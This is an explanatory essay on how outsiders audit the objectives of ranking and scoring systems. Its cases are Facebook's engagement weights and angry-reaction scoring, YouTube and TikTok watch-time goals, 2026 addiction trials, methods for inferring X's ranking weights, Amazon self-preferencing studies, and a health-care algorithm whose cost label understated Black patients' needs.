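Facebook measured success in points: one for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare.

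In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as the company had predicted. Comments declined more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Facebook kept the change, so it was willing to give up some viewing time for more interaction and more daily users. It did so even though many users had told it in surveys that summer that the quality of their feeds had dropped. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of either fall, so their article doesn't show how much Facebook gave up.

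People outside Facebook complained too. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote that the formula was not rewarding posts that led to meaningful interactions and that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook (BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018), but Facebook's own data scientists similarly concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

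They then singled out one component, "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests on civic and health posts, reducing this component cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo about the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

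That sentence sets a launch condition that appears in no formula. A "material" loss of MSI would block the launch, however much misinformation the change removed. The memo leaves some uncertainty, because Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large a loss counted as material, and the wording is Stepanov's record of a meeting, written for colleagues. The condition also didn't apply uniformly, since Facebook was already making the change for civic and health posts and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

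### Five likes for an angry face

Facebook had added five emoji reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". Merrill and Oremus trace how much each counted.

| Period | Value of a reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 for every reaction |
| From 2018 | 4 for every reaction |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 for every reaction |
| From September 2020 | 0 for "angry", 2 for "love" and "sad" |

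The original argument for weighting emoji reactions more heavily than likes was that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so signals a stronger response. Facebook said publicly in 2017 that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes", which understated the actual ratio of five to one.

Staff suspected early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. That year employees proposed cutting the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero, but a plan to do so worldwide was stopped at the last minute. The proposal came up again, and the weights still did not change. They eventually changed, partly because further research found that people consistently disliked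 getting angry reactions on their own posts.

A staff member later explained Facebook's 2019 refusal by writing that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types." Managers were apparently reluctant to rule that one emotion should count for less than another, and some employees had defended anger as a core human emotion or as essential to protest movements. If that was the reason, an auditor can learn little about r from the refusal, which need not mean that Facebook accepted misinformation in return for engagement. When Facebook did set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were just as active as before, which suggests that keeping the weight had not increased activity.

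Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the article's headline about five points for anger, because Facebook had given all the new emojis the same weight. The number of clicks supports the objection. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied about 2.1 billion points and love reactions 55 billion, which puts anger below 2% of the total. But that share is an average over all posts. On a post that mostly made people furious, nearly every response would have earned five points, and those were the posts that worried the researchers.

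Facebook set other weights very high because it wanted people to adopt new features, and these weights had little to do with what users valued. Live video could count for up to 600 times the usual value, until the company capped the figure at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. An auditor who read the 600 as an estimate of how much viewers valued live video would have been wrong, because Facebook chose it for marketing reasons.

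### Watch time at YouTube and TikTok

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. As Narayanan recounts in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and YouTube switched to expected watch time, which counts a video as zero minutes if the viewer doesn't click on it. In an invented example, 20% of people click on a lurid thumbnail and watch for half a minute on average, while 5% click on a plain one and watch for six minutes. The lurid video ranks higher by clicks, but the plain one ranks higher by expected watch time, with 0.3 minutes against 0.1.

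YouTube's company target soon matched its ranking objective. In 2013 it set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, according to *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026). The trial, in Los Angeles, was for a lawsuit by a young woman who said that YouTube and Meta's Instagram had addicted her as a child. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, told the jury that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value (*YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction*, Channels TV, 2026). He added that a lot of scrolling would mean the recommendations had failed.

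The remark about scrolling is fair, since time spent looking for a video is not time spent watching one. But it does not refute the point about the goal, because YouTube set out to increase hours watched, even if its purpose was to provide value.

For TikTok the public has a formula. Milli, Pierson and Garg's *Choosing the Right Weights* quotes it from leaked documents:

P(like) × w_like + P(comment) × w_comment + E[playtime] × w_playtime + P(play) × w_play

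TikTok's formula is a weighted sum like Facebook's and X's, except that E[playtime] is a predicted viewing time rather than a probability. The quoted formula doesn't include the values of the weights, which only TikTok or a regulator such as the European Commission could supply.

The formula also fits imperfectly with other evidence. Narayanan notes that TikTok's own documentation lists watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and that videos under 15 seconds still dominated the app after it allowed longer ones. A bonus for finishing would favour short videos, but the formula has no such term, and its playtime term, if anything, favours long ones. Perhaps the leaked version was simplified for new staff, or completion enters the calculation elsewhere. Either way, an auditor shouldn't treat the leak as the whole objective function.

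### Time goals in court

The Los Angeles jury also saw documents about Meta's goals. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted to increase users' time spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Other documents included goals to raise the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13. Zuckerberg replied that the email was more than ten years old and its context forgotten, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

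The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, contrasted such documents with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that Instagram did not give its employees goals to increase time spent. According to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, Zuckerberg answered that the company used to have time goals but had deliberately moved to "utility", and that people will use a thing more if it is valuable to them. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he dated the move to "sometime during 2017" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*), which fits the timing of MSI.

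Two later documents fit less well. *Takeaways*, a CNN report by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, describes a 2022 list of "milestones" in which Instagram projected that average daily use would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. In another document Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, named a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg said that milestones were what the company expected to see if it did good work, not goals, and that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against its competitors.

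A forecast and a target can be the same number on the same slide, but an auditor could tell them apart by what happens when a team falls short. With a target, somebody loses a bonus, has to explain the gap, or gets more engineers to close it. Performance reviews and launch records from 2023 onwards would settle whether Instagram's 46 minutes worked like that. They would also show what Instagram did with changes that raised satisfaction but lowered viewing time. If people do use the app more when they value it more, most documents will look the same whether the company is pursuing value or use, and only its decisions on those changes will show which.

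On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by both companies had been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. US law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, and the jury was not deciding what the ranking formula maximised.

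The New Mexico jury had reached its verdict the day before, and Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who welcomed both results. Settlements then cut the supply of evidence and ended cases before juries could make findings about the companies' goals. Patton (2026), in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*, reported that YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June, a month before another Los Angeles trial. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end a federal trial in Oakland and settle claims by 47 states, according to Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. The deal came before Zuckerberg could testify there, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

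Outsiders therefore know less about what Meta ranks for now than about what it ranked for in 2018. Zuckerberg has testified that Instagram focuses on "utility and value", and Meta's engineers have described using viewers' survey answers to improve the ranking of Reels. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. That October a spokesperson confirmed that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero. The current weights and launch conditions are not public, and the figure of "30 points for a comment" comes from a 2018 document, so it can't be assumed to be part of Facebook's formula today.

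### Checking a leaked memo

Age is the easiest weakness to correct for, because most documents are dated. Selection is harder to correct for. Frances Haugen chose which Facebook files to copy, and Lanier chose which exhibits would help a client. Companies also select, by withholding communications with their lawyers under attorney-client privilege. The judge who approved Meta's August settlement was concerned about how the company was handling that privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The absence of a goal from a trial record is therefore weak evidence that the goal did not exist.

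What an internal document reveals depends partly on who wrote it. Facebook employees posted a great deal on internal forums, and a former member of the company's integrity staff argued in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that this "posting culture" makes the leaks easy to misread. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author answered "Probably" and added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". That was one employee's view, and employees may know only their own team's metric. Even the more formal 2019 proposals to devalue the angry reaction did not become policy for months.

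An auditor can often tell whether a change described in a document was made by looking for a record of its launch. Gizmodo's directory of the leaked Facebook files lists a note marked "LAUNCH" and titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health". The note matches Hagey and Horwitz's account of the spring 2020 change and distinguishes that change from the wider version that Stepanov only proposed.

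The note comes from the same leak, so it is not independent confirmation. Two newspapers reported five points for a reaction, but their agreement adds little because both were reading Haugen's files. Admissions from people with a reason to deny something are stronger evidence. Zuckerberg conceded in the New Mexico deposition that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals", and Facebook's spokesperson confirmed the zero weight on anger. Outside data can also help. If the angry reaction lost its weight in September 2020, posts that attracted many angry reactions should have started to lose reach at about that time, and a researcher with records of reach could look for the drop.

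None of these checks corrects the bias from how documents were selected. An auditor with the power to demand documents can correct it by requesting a complete series, such as every launch review from a dozen randomly chosen weeks, with the test results that managers saw and the changes they refused. This sample would not depend on which documents either side in a lawsuit selected, and it would include the refusals needed to calculate the prices.

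## Can outsiders infer the objective from what a system shows people?

Few researchers can demand a company's launch reviews, so most record what a system shows people and try to infer which goal produced it. They have become fairly good at measuring what a ranking promotes. Recovering the formula behind it is much harder, and for some formulas no amount of data would be enough.

### Collecting what people see

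The simplest method is scraping, in which a program visits pages and saves their contents. A scraper with no account and no history receives an unpersonalised page, so it suits a shop's search results better than a social media feed.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open several accounts for invented users, give them identical settings, and vary one thing, such as who they follow. They run all the accounts at the same time and save what each one receives. Some differences will be due to chance, so a careful design includes pairs of identical accounts. Suppose identical accounts typically differ in 3 of their first 20 posts, while accounts that follow different people differ in 9. The difference in who they follow then probably explains about 6 of the 9.

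Sock-puppet audits give researchers the most control, because they decide everything an account does. They can have one account linger on posts without liking them and another like posts without lingering, though real people rarely separate the two so neatly. But Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, warn that these accounts are likely to imitate real users imperfectly, particularly when more than the first few interactions matter. Websites may also require a phone number for each account or block the ones they detect. Even a perfect imitation would show only how the system treats someone who behaves that way, not how common that behaviour is.

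In data donation, real users hand over records of their own activity. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, asked American shoppers for their Amazon order histories back to January 2022, well over a year before the study began. No other outside method can recover past activity this way. But the company decides what the record contains. An order history, for example, lists what somebody bought, not the alternatives that appeared above it.

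A browser extension can capture those alternatives because it saves each page as the volunteer sees it, including any personalisation. Researchers then know what real people received but have less idea why. If older volunteers see more political posts, the cause could be their age, their friends or what they clicked on last year. Volunteers are also unusual in being willing to let academics watch them browse, and an extension for desktop Chrome misses everything they do in a phone app.

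Extensions can also alter a page before the user sees it. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built one that reorders a person's X feed in real time according to whichever of 78 values the person selects. Researchers can use the same technique to hide or move items for a randomly chosen half of their volunteers, so they can run an experiment without the platform's help. But they can rearrange only what the platform has already sent to the browser, so they can't test what it held back.

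### What to compare a feed with

A feed may be full of angry posts just because the user follows angry people. Auditors usually compare the ranked feed with a chronological feed from the same accounts, which controls for whom the user follows and what those accounts posted.

The chronological feed doesn't account for everything the user wants. Milli and colleagues point out that someone may prefer their friends' angrier posts but have no way to ask for them. A ranking that promoted those posts would differ from the chronological feed but still give the user what they wanted.

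The baseline also shifts over time. A ranking influences whom people follow and what authors learn to write, so a long-standing user's chronological feed already reflects some of the algorithm's past effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, but moving people the other way did not produce the opposite shift. The paper attributes this asymmetry to accounts that people had started following because of the algorithm and kept following after it was off.

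### Working backwards to the weights

Suppose that researchers have thousands of pairs of posts and know which post in each pair the feed placed higher. They want to recover the ranking weights. A standard approach treats the order as slightly random:

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(xᵢ − xⱼ)))

Here xᵢ is the list of predictions for post i, such as the chance of a like or a reply, and w is the list of weights. The expression w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) multiplies each difference between the two posts' predictions by its weight and adds up the results. Each post has a 50% chance of coming first if their scores are equal, and post i has about an 88% chance if its score is 2 higher. Software searches for the weights that make the observed orderings most probable.

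Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the search can estimate those ratios, such as how many likes a reply is worth, but not the absolute size of the weights. Doubling every score would make the order look less random in the formula, but researchers don't know how random the real system is, so they can't distinguish large weights in a noisy system from small weights in a less noisy one.

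Outsiders can't infer even the ratio between two weights if the signals always move together. Suppose every post's predicted chance of a reply is a tenth of its predicted chance of a like, L. With a weight of 0.5 on likes and 5 on replies, the score is 0.5L + 5 × 0.1L = L. With a weight of 1 on likes and 0 on replies, the score is also L. The two feeds would be identical, although only the first company values replies. Real signals aren't perfectly correlated, but popular posts tend to get more of everything, so estimates of the separate weights can be very imprecise. The most informative posts are the unusual ones with many likes and hardly any replies.

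A single pair of posts can still reveal something. Say that only likes and replies count, and that the feed places post A (like 0.10, reply 0.004) above post B (like 0.04, reply 0.015). If a reply is worth r likes, then

0.10 + 0.004r > 0.04 + 0.015r

so 0.06 > 0.011r, and r is below about 5.5. Another pair might supply a lower bound. If a post with predictions of 0.05 and 0.018 beats one with 0.08 and 0.010, then r is above 3.75. With enough pairs the range becomes narrow.

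The inference fails because it assumes that only likes and replies count. A and B are the recipe and the parking argument, and X's August 2026 weights rank the recipe higher because of copied links, even though a reply is worth ten likes. A researcher who didn't know that copied links mattered would confidently but wrongly put r below 5.5. Adding reposts and copied links at their published values raises the limit to about 15.5, which allows for the true figure. Without the published list, nobody outside the company could be sure they had included every signal.

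Outsiders also don't see the system's predictions for each viewer. They see that post A has 1,000 likes and 40 replies, and perhaps that 10,000 people have viewed it. Dividing by views gives a like rate of 0.10 and a reply rate of 0.004, but these are averages over everyone who saw the post, and a particular viewer may never reply to strangers. The counts also partly result from the ranking, since more people see a post near the top and so it collects more likes.

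These errors weaken the bounds. Suppose the researchers know only that A's lead in likes was between 0.04 and 0.08, and that B's lead in replies was between 0.005 and 0.017. The highest ratio consistent with those ranges is 0.08 ÷ 0.005, so they can conclude only that a reply is worth less than 16 likes. If they can't rule out that this viewer was equally likely to reply to both posts, they have no upper limit. Collecting more pairs averages out random errors, but not systematic ones such as the effect of position.

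Shops are a slightly easier case, because economists have long experience of estimating what buyers want. Reimers and Waldfogel (2023), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, suppose that a platform ranks each product by an index:

I = κ₁ ln(price) + κ₂δ + ψ × own + error

In this index, δ is the product's appeal to buyers regardless of its position on the page, and "own" equals 1 for products that the platform has a special interest in selling. If κ₁ is zero, the ranking serves buyers alone. If κ₁ equals κ₂, its goal is total revenue. If ψ is not zero, the platform is favouring or penalising a group of products for reasons that help neither buyers nor sellers as a whole. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the index for Amazon's Kindle deals and for hotel searches on Expedia. They needed sales data and an estimate of how much a higher position increases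 sales, so that they could separate a product's appeal from the effect of its position. Researchers can rarely get both unless the platform cooperates or the law requires it to share data.

### What did X's ranking promote?

Researchers can also study what kinds of posts a ranking favours without trying to infer the weights. They don't need a complete list of signals to do this.

Milli and colleagues' experiment with 806 Twitter users found more anger and hostility in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one. Participants judged each tweet's tone and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. On average, they rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. The common complaint that the algorithm shows people things they don't want was therefore true of political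 tweets but not of the timeline as a whole.

Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. In Milli and colleagues' experiment, however, that timeline did worse than chronological order at showing people the political tweets they said they wanted. A system built to maximise engagement could easily produce both results, but one built to maximise what users say they want should not have produced the second. The experiment therefore counts against that objective, though many others would fit the results. It also covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general (56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in a national survey).

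*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) applied a different standard, whether the feed matched people's own values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants said how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A browser extension recorded their "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

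Posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society did well in the ranking, while posts about caring and dependability did badly. On a scale from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (identical), people's own values correlated moderately with those of the accounts they followed, at 0.302, and slightly negatively with those the ranking amplified, at −0.150.

To find out why, the researchers looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after installing the extension.

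| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to argue. If X weighted replies heavily, its ranking system would have learned to show people more posts to argue with, and their further replies would have reinforced that pattern. Epstein and colleagues think this could explain why the mismatch was worse for Democrats, who replied to posts that conflicted with their values.

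The party gap is better supported than the explanation through replies. A second, preregistered study found the gap again, but this time the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.037), so the study did not fully support the claim that X's ranking works against everybody's values. For the explanation through replies, the researchers had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so the explanation would rest on about 65 replies. The researchers say it still needs a causal test.

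The best support for it came from X. After the study appeared, the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and that X had known about it. As 404 Media reported, Bier said that X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026 and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (The August code raises the reply weight for mutual followers from 5 to 20, so the 15 may have been added rather than multiplied.) Outsiders can't run this kind of test because they can't change a weight and watch the result. Bier gave no data, but his account is more believable because it is awkward for someone from X to admit.

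### Is what people say a better standard than what they do?

Both studies judge a ranking by people's answers to questions. Many economists would object that behaviour is better evidence, because people give up nothing by answering, and their answers may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. If somebody says they want careful reporting but then reads celebrity gossip, their reading is arguably a more accurate guide to what they want than their answer.

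In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. To reduce the temptation to look good, the interviewers asked them to put together a feed for an invented person. The participants chose better sources than those in a feed that maximised engagement, and found the result more satisfying. Choosing for someone else doesn't fully remove the bias, since people also choose healthier lunches for others than for themselves. And because the study deliberately excluded people whose words matched their behaviour, it can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

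Stated preferences have their own biases. Milli and colleagues rebuilt timelines from the tweets people said they wanted. These timelines were less hostile, but almost all of the improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

Values are a further step away from preferences. Someone who cares about nature may very much want to read about an oil spill, and a furious reply to a cruel post can express care. A method that compares a post's values with its reader's would score both as mismatches. Labelling the values also adds some error. The classifier that Kolluri and colleagues built for a similar purpose agreed with human raters in 81.2% of cases on whether a value was present. Random mistakes would mostly pull the correlations towards zero, but mislabelling outrage at cruelty could create a mismatch where none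 existed.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared the two standards by recommending articles based on either what people actually wanted or what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose articles of the first kind and enjoyed them more. Articles of the second kind left them feeling that their time had been better spent, and made them more willing to pay for the service and to use it again. Which recommendations were better depends on whether the measure is enjoyment or time well spent, and the choice of measure can't be made from the data.

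Still, the economists' objection doesn't justify ignoring what people say. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. If so, the answers contain information that clicks don't, and even a company that cares only about keeping its users has a reason to survey them.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, to test whether a feed could follow people's stated values. A language model labelled the values in posts from each person's own X feed, and the researchers re-sorted the posts using a weight for each value. In the first experiment the weights came from a questionnaire. In the second, participants set them with controls and watched the feed change. They then saw the new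 feed beside X's original, without labels, and could tell which was which, although this became harder as they combined more values.

The researchers also compared 188 of the re-sorted feeds with the originals, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.06, which means the two feeds would put a random pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, barely above chance. X's ranking evidently didn't track the values the participants chose. That alone doesn't make it a bad ranking, since a feed sorted alphabetically would also score close to zero, and people don't necessarily prefer a feed they can recognise. Epstein, who also worked on this study, told 404 Media that feeds built on values could become "value echo chambers".

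### Does Amazon favour its own products?

On a marketplace, auditors can ask more narrowly whether a product ranks higher because the platform owns it. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from engaging in this practice, called self-preferencing.

The basic test is a regression. Researchers collect search results, record everything they can see about each product, and ask whether the platform's own products still rank higher than those characteristics would predict. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, did this with a browser extension that recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 shoppers in 2022. Their equation was roughly

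rank = α × Amazon brand + β × sponsored + γ × visible characteristics + an adjustment for each search

Rank 1 is the top of the page, so a negative α means that Amazon's brands rank higher. Before the researchers controlled for products' visible characteristics, α was −6.16, an advantage of about six places. But Amazon's brands were also cheaper ($26 on average, against $38 for other products in the same searches) and had far more customer ratings. After controls for price, ratings, delivery and relevance to the search, α was −3.84, an advantage of just under four places. Paying for a sponsored slot was worth about 6.55 places, so the advantage of being an Amazon brand was nearly 60% as large.

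Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost the opposite in Germany, France and the UK. They measured how visible each product was across the whole marketplace. They first followed products whose default seller changed between Amazon and another company, so the product itself stayed the same. Products were more visible when Amazon was the seller in only one of eight samples, by 4.9%. They then compared Amazon Basics, the company's own brand, with close rivals and found it 46% to 49.5% less visible.

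Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of controls. When Jürgensmeier and Skiera compared default sellers, they adjusted for how well each product was selling. That makes sense if good sales justify a good position. But a good position also increases sales, so if Amazon had favoured its own offers, some of the favouritism would have shown up as higher sales and the adjustment would have removed it.

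### The problem of unobserved quality

Leaving sales out causes the opposite problem. Shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons that don't appear on the page, such as fewer disappointments or easier returns. If Amazon ranked products purely by how often people click on and buy them, its own brands could still rank higher than their price and ratings would predict, and α would be negative without any favouritism. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that click and purchase rates might justify the positions they found, but they couldn't observe those rates, and adding more controls helps only with qualities that somebody has measured.

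An outcome-based test compares how well products sell, so it doesn't require a list of everything that makes a product good. If a platform ranks only by expected sales, its own products in tenth place should sell about as well as other companies' products in tenth place. If they sell worse, the platform has ranked them too high. In simulations, Reimers and Waldfogel found that this test worked when some aspects of quality were hidden, where a regression based on product qualities could go wrong. On real data from Amazon, Expedia and Spotify, however, the two methods sometimes gave contradictory results. The outcome-based test also needs sales figures, which platforms rarely share.

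Outsiders can also infer an objective from when the results change. In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites, collecting 8.2 million usable listings. Amazon's brands ranked 24 places higher than their visible characteristics predicted, one of the largest advantages among the 143 brands compared. Hidden quality could explain the advantage, but can't easily explain why it fell abruptly from about 30 places to about 20 in autumn 2023, shortly after the EU designated Amazon as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act. Other major brands' positions did not change. Products don't become less appealing overnight, so Amazon had almost certainly changed how it treated its own brands.

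The drop shows that the treatment changed, but not that the earlier ranking was unfair or that the remaining 20-place advantage is. It also doesn't show that the EU caused the change, because the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in the same month as the designation and the advantage shrank outside Europe too. In March 2024 Amazon reported to the EU that its ranking models "do not differentiate" between its own products and other sellers'. Amazon wrote this after the drop, so it could be true without applying to the summer of 2023.

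According to Waldfogel, a later version of the study found that only about a quarter of the change came from the same products moving down the page. The rest came from Amazon products entering or dropping out of the top 150 results. Farronato and colleagues' regression compared only products that appeared in the results, so it would have missed any favouritism in selecting them.

Randomisation is the cleanest solution. *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) gives the example of a prominent slot where 12% of shoppers click on the platform's own offers and 10% click on similar offers from other sellers. The difference could come from quality that the researcher can't see. If the difference disappeared when the platform assigned the slot at random among offers it expected to do equally well, the extra clicks had reflected merit. Haupt would let a platform rank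 its own product higher only to the extent that an accurate forecast of shoppers' responses justifies it. However, the platform controls both the forecasts and the slot.

A browser extension gives outsiders some of the same power. In a 2025 study, Farronato and colleagues randomly assigned shoppers to see Amazon as usual, with Amazon's brands hidden by the extension, or with random products hidden. People who couldn't see Amazon's brands bought similar products that had fewer reviews, and didn't search harder or go to other shops more often. The researchers used these choices to model what shoppers want. In the model, removing Amazon's brands cut consumer surplus (what a purchase is worth to the buyer beyond its price) by 5.5%, according to their latest figures. Moving the brands down to the positions that their visible characteristics justified also hurt shoppers slightly, because a sizeable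 minority liked Amazon's brands and benefited from finding them quickly.

This is some evidence that the hidden quality was real, at least for those shoppers. They joined the study between June and early October 2023, when Waldfogel's estimate of Amazon's advantage was still near its peak, so the result is not just a product of the later demotion. (One of the three economists, Andrey Fradkin, became an Amazon employee in August 2025, after the research was complete.) But the model covers only the short run, in which rival sellers can change their prices but not leave. Consumer surplus also excludes, by definition, whatever those sellers lost by appearing lower on the page.

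## What happens when the predicted label is not the real goal?

When a system scores patients, defendants or job applicants, an auditor can often find out what it predicts, whereas an outsider studying Amazon's search results has to infer an undisclosed objective. The harder question is whether the system predicts the right thing. The label is usually a proxy from an institution's records, such as treatment costs for medical need, arrests for offending, or past hiring decisions for ability. A model can predict the proxy accurately and still lead institutions to help or punish the wrong people.

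### A care-management score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

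The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. They got the scores, and medical and insurance records for 2013 to 2015, from a large academic hospital that used the product. The records covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

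Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure medical need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Test results and clinic readings showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

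The gap came from the label. The software did not use race as an input. It used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next, and it did this well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted spending correctly was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Everybody in the study had insurance, so to explain the lower spending the researchers pointed to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination in patients' dealings with doctors.

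Of the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. To estimate what the share would be without the gap in health, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share rose to 46.5%. No working model produced that figure. When the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the differences were smaller:

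| Label | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, whereas a model has to forecast them, which probably explains some of the gap between 26.7% and 46.5%. Even so, the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while most measures of performance changed only modestly. A hospital that compared the models on accuracy could easily have thought the choice unimportant.

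The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients from its national data. It found Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

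### Care-management scores since 2019

Most care management programmes still rank patients by their predicted future cost or use of care, according to *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026).

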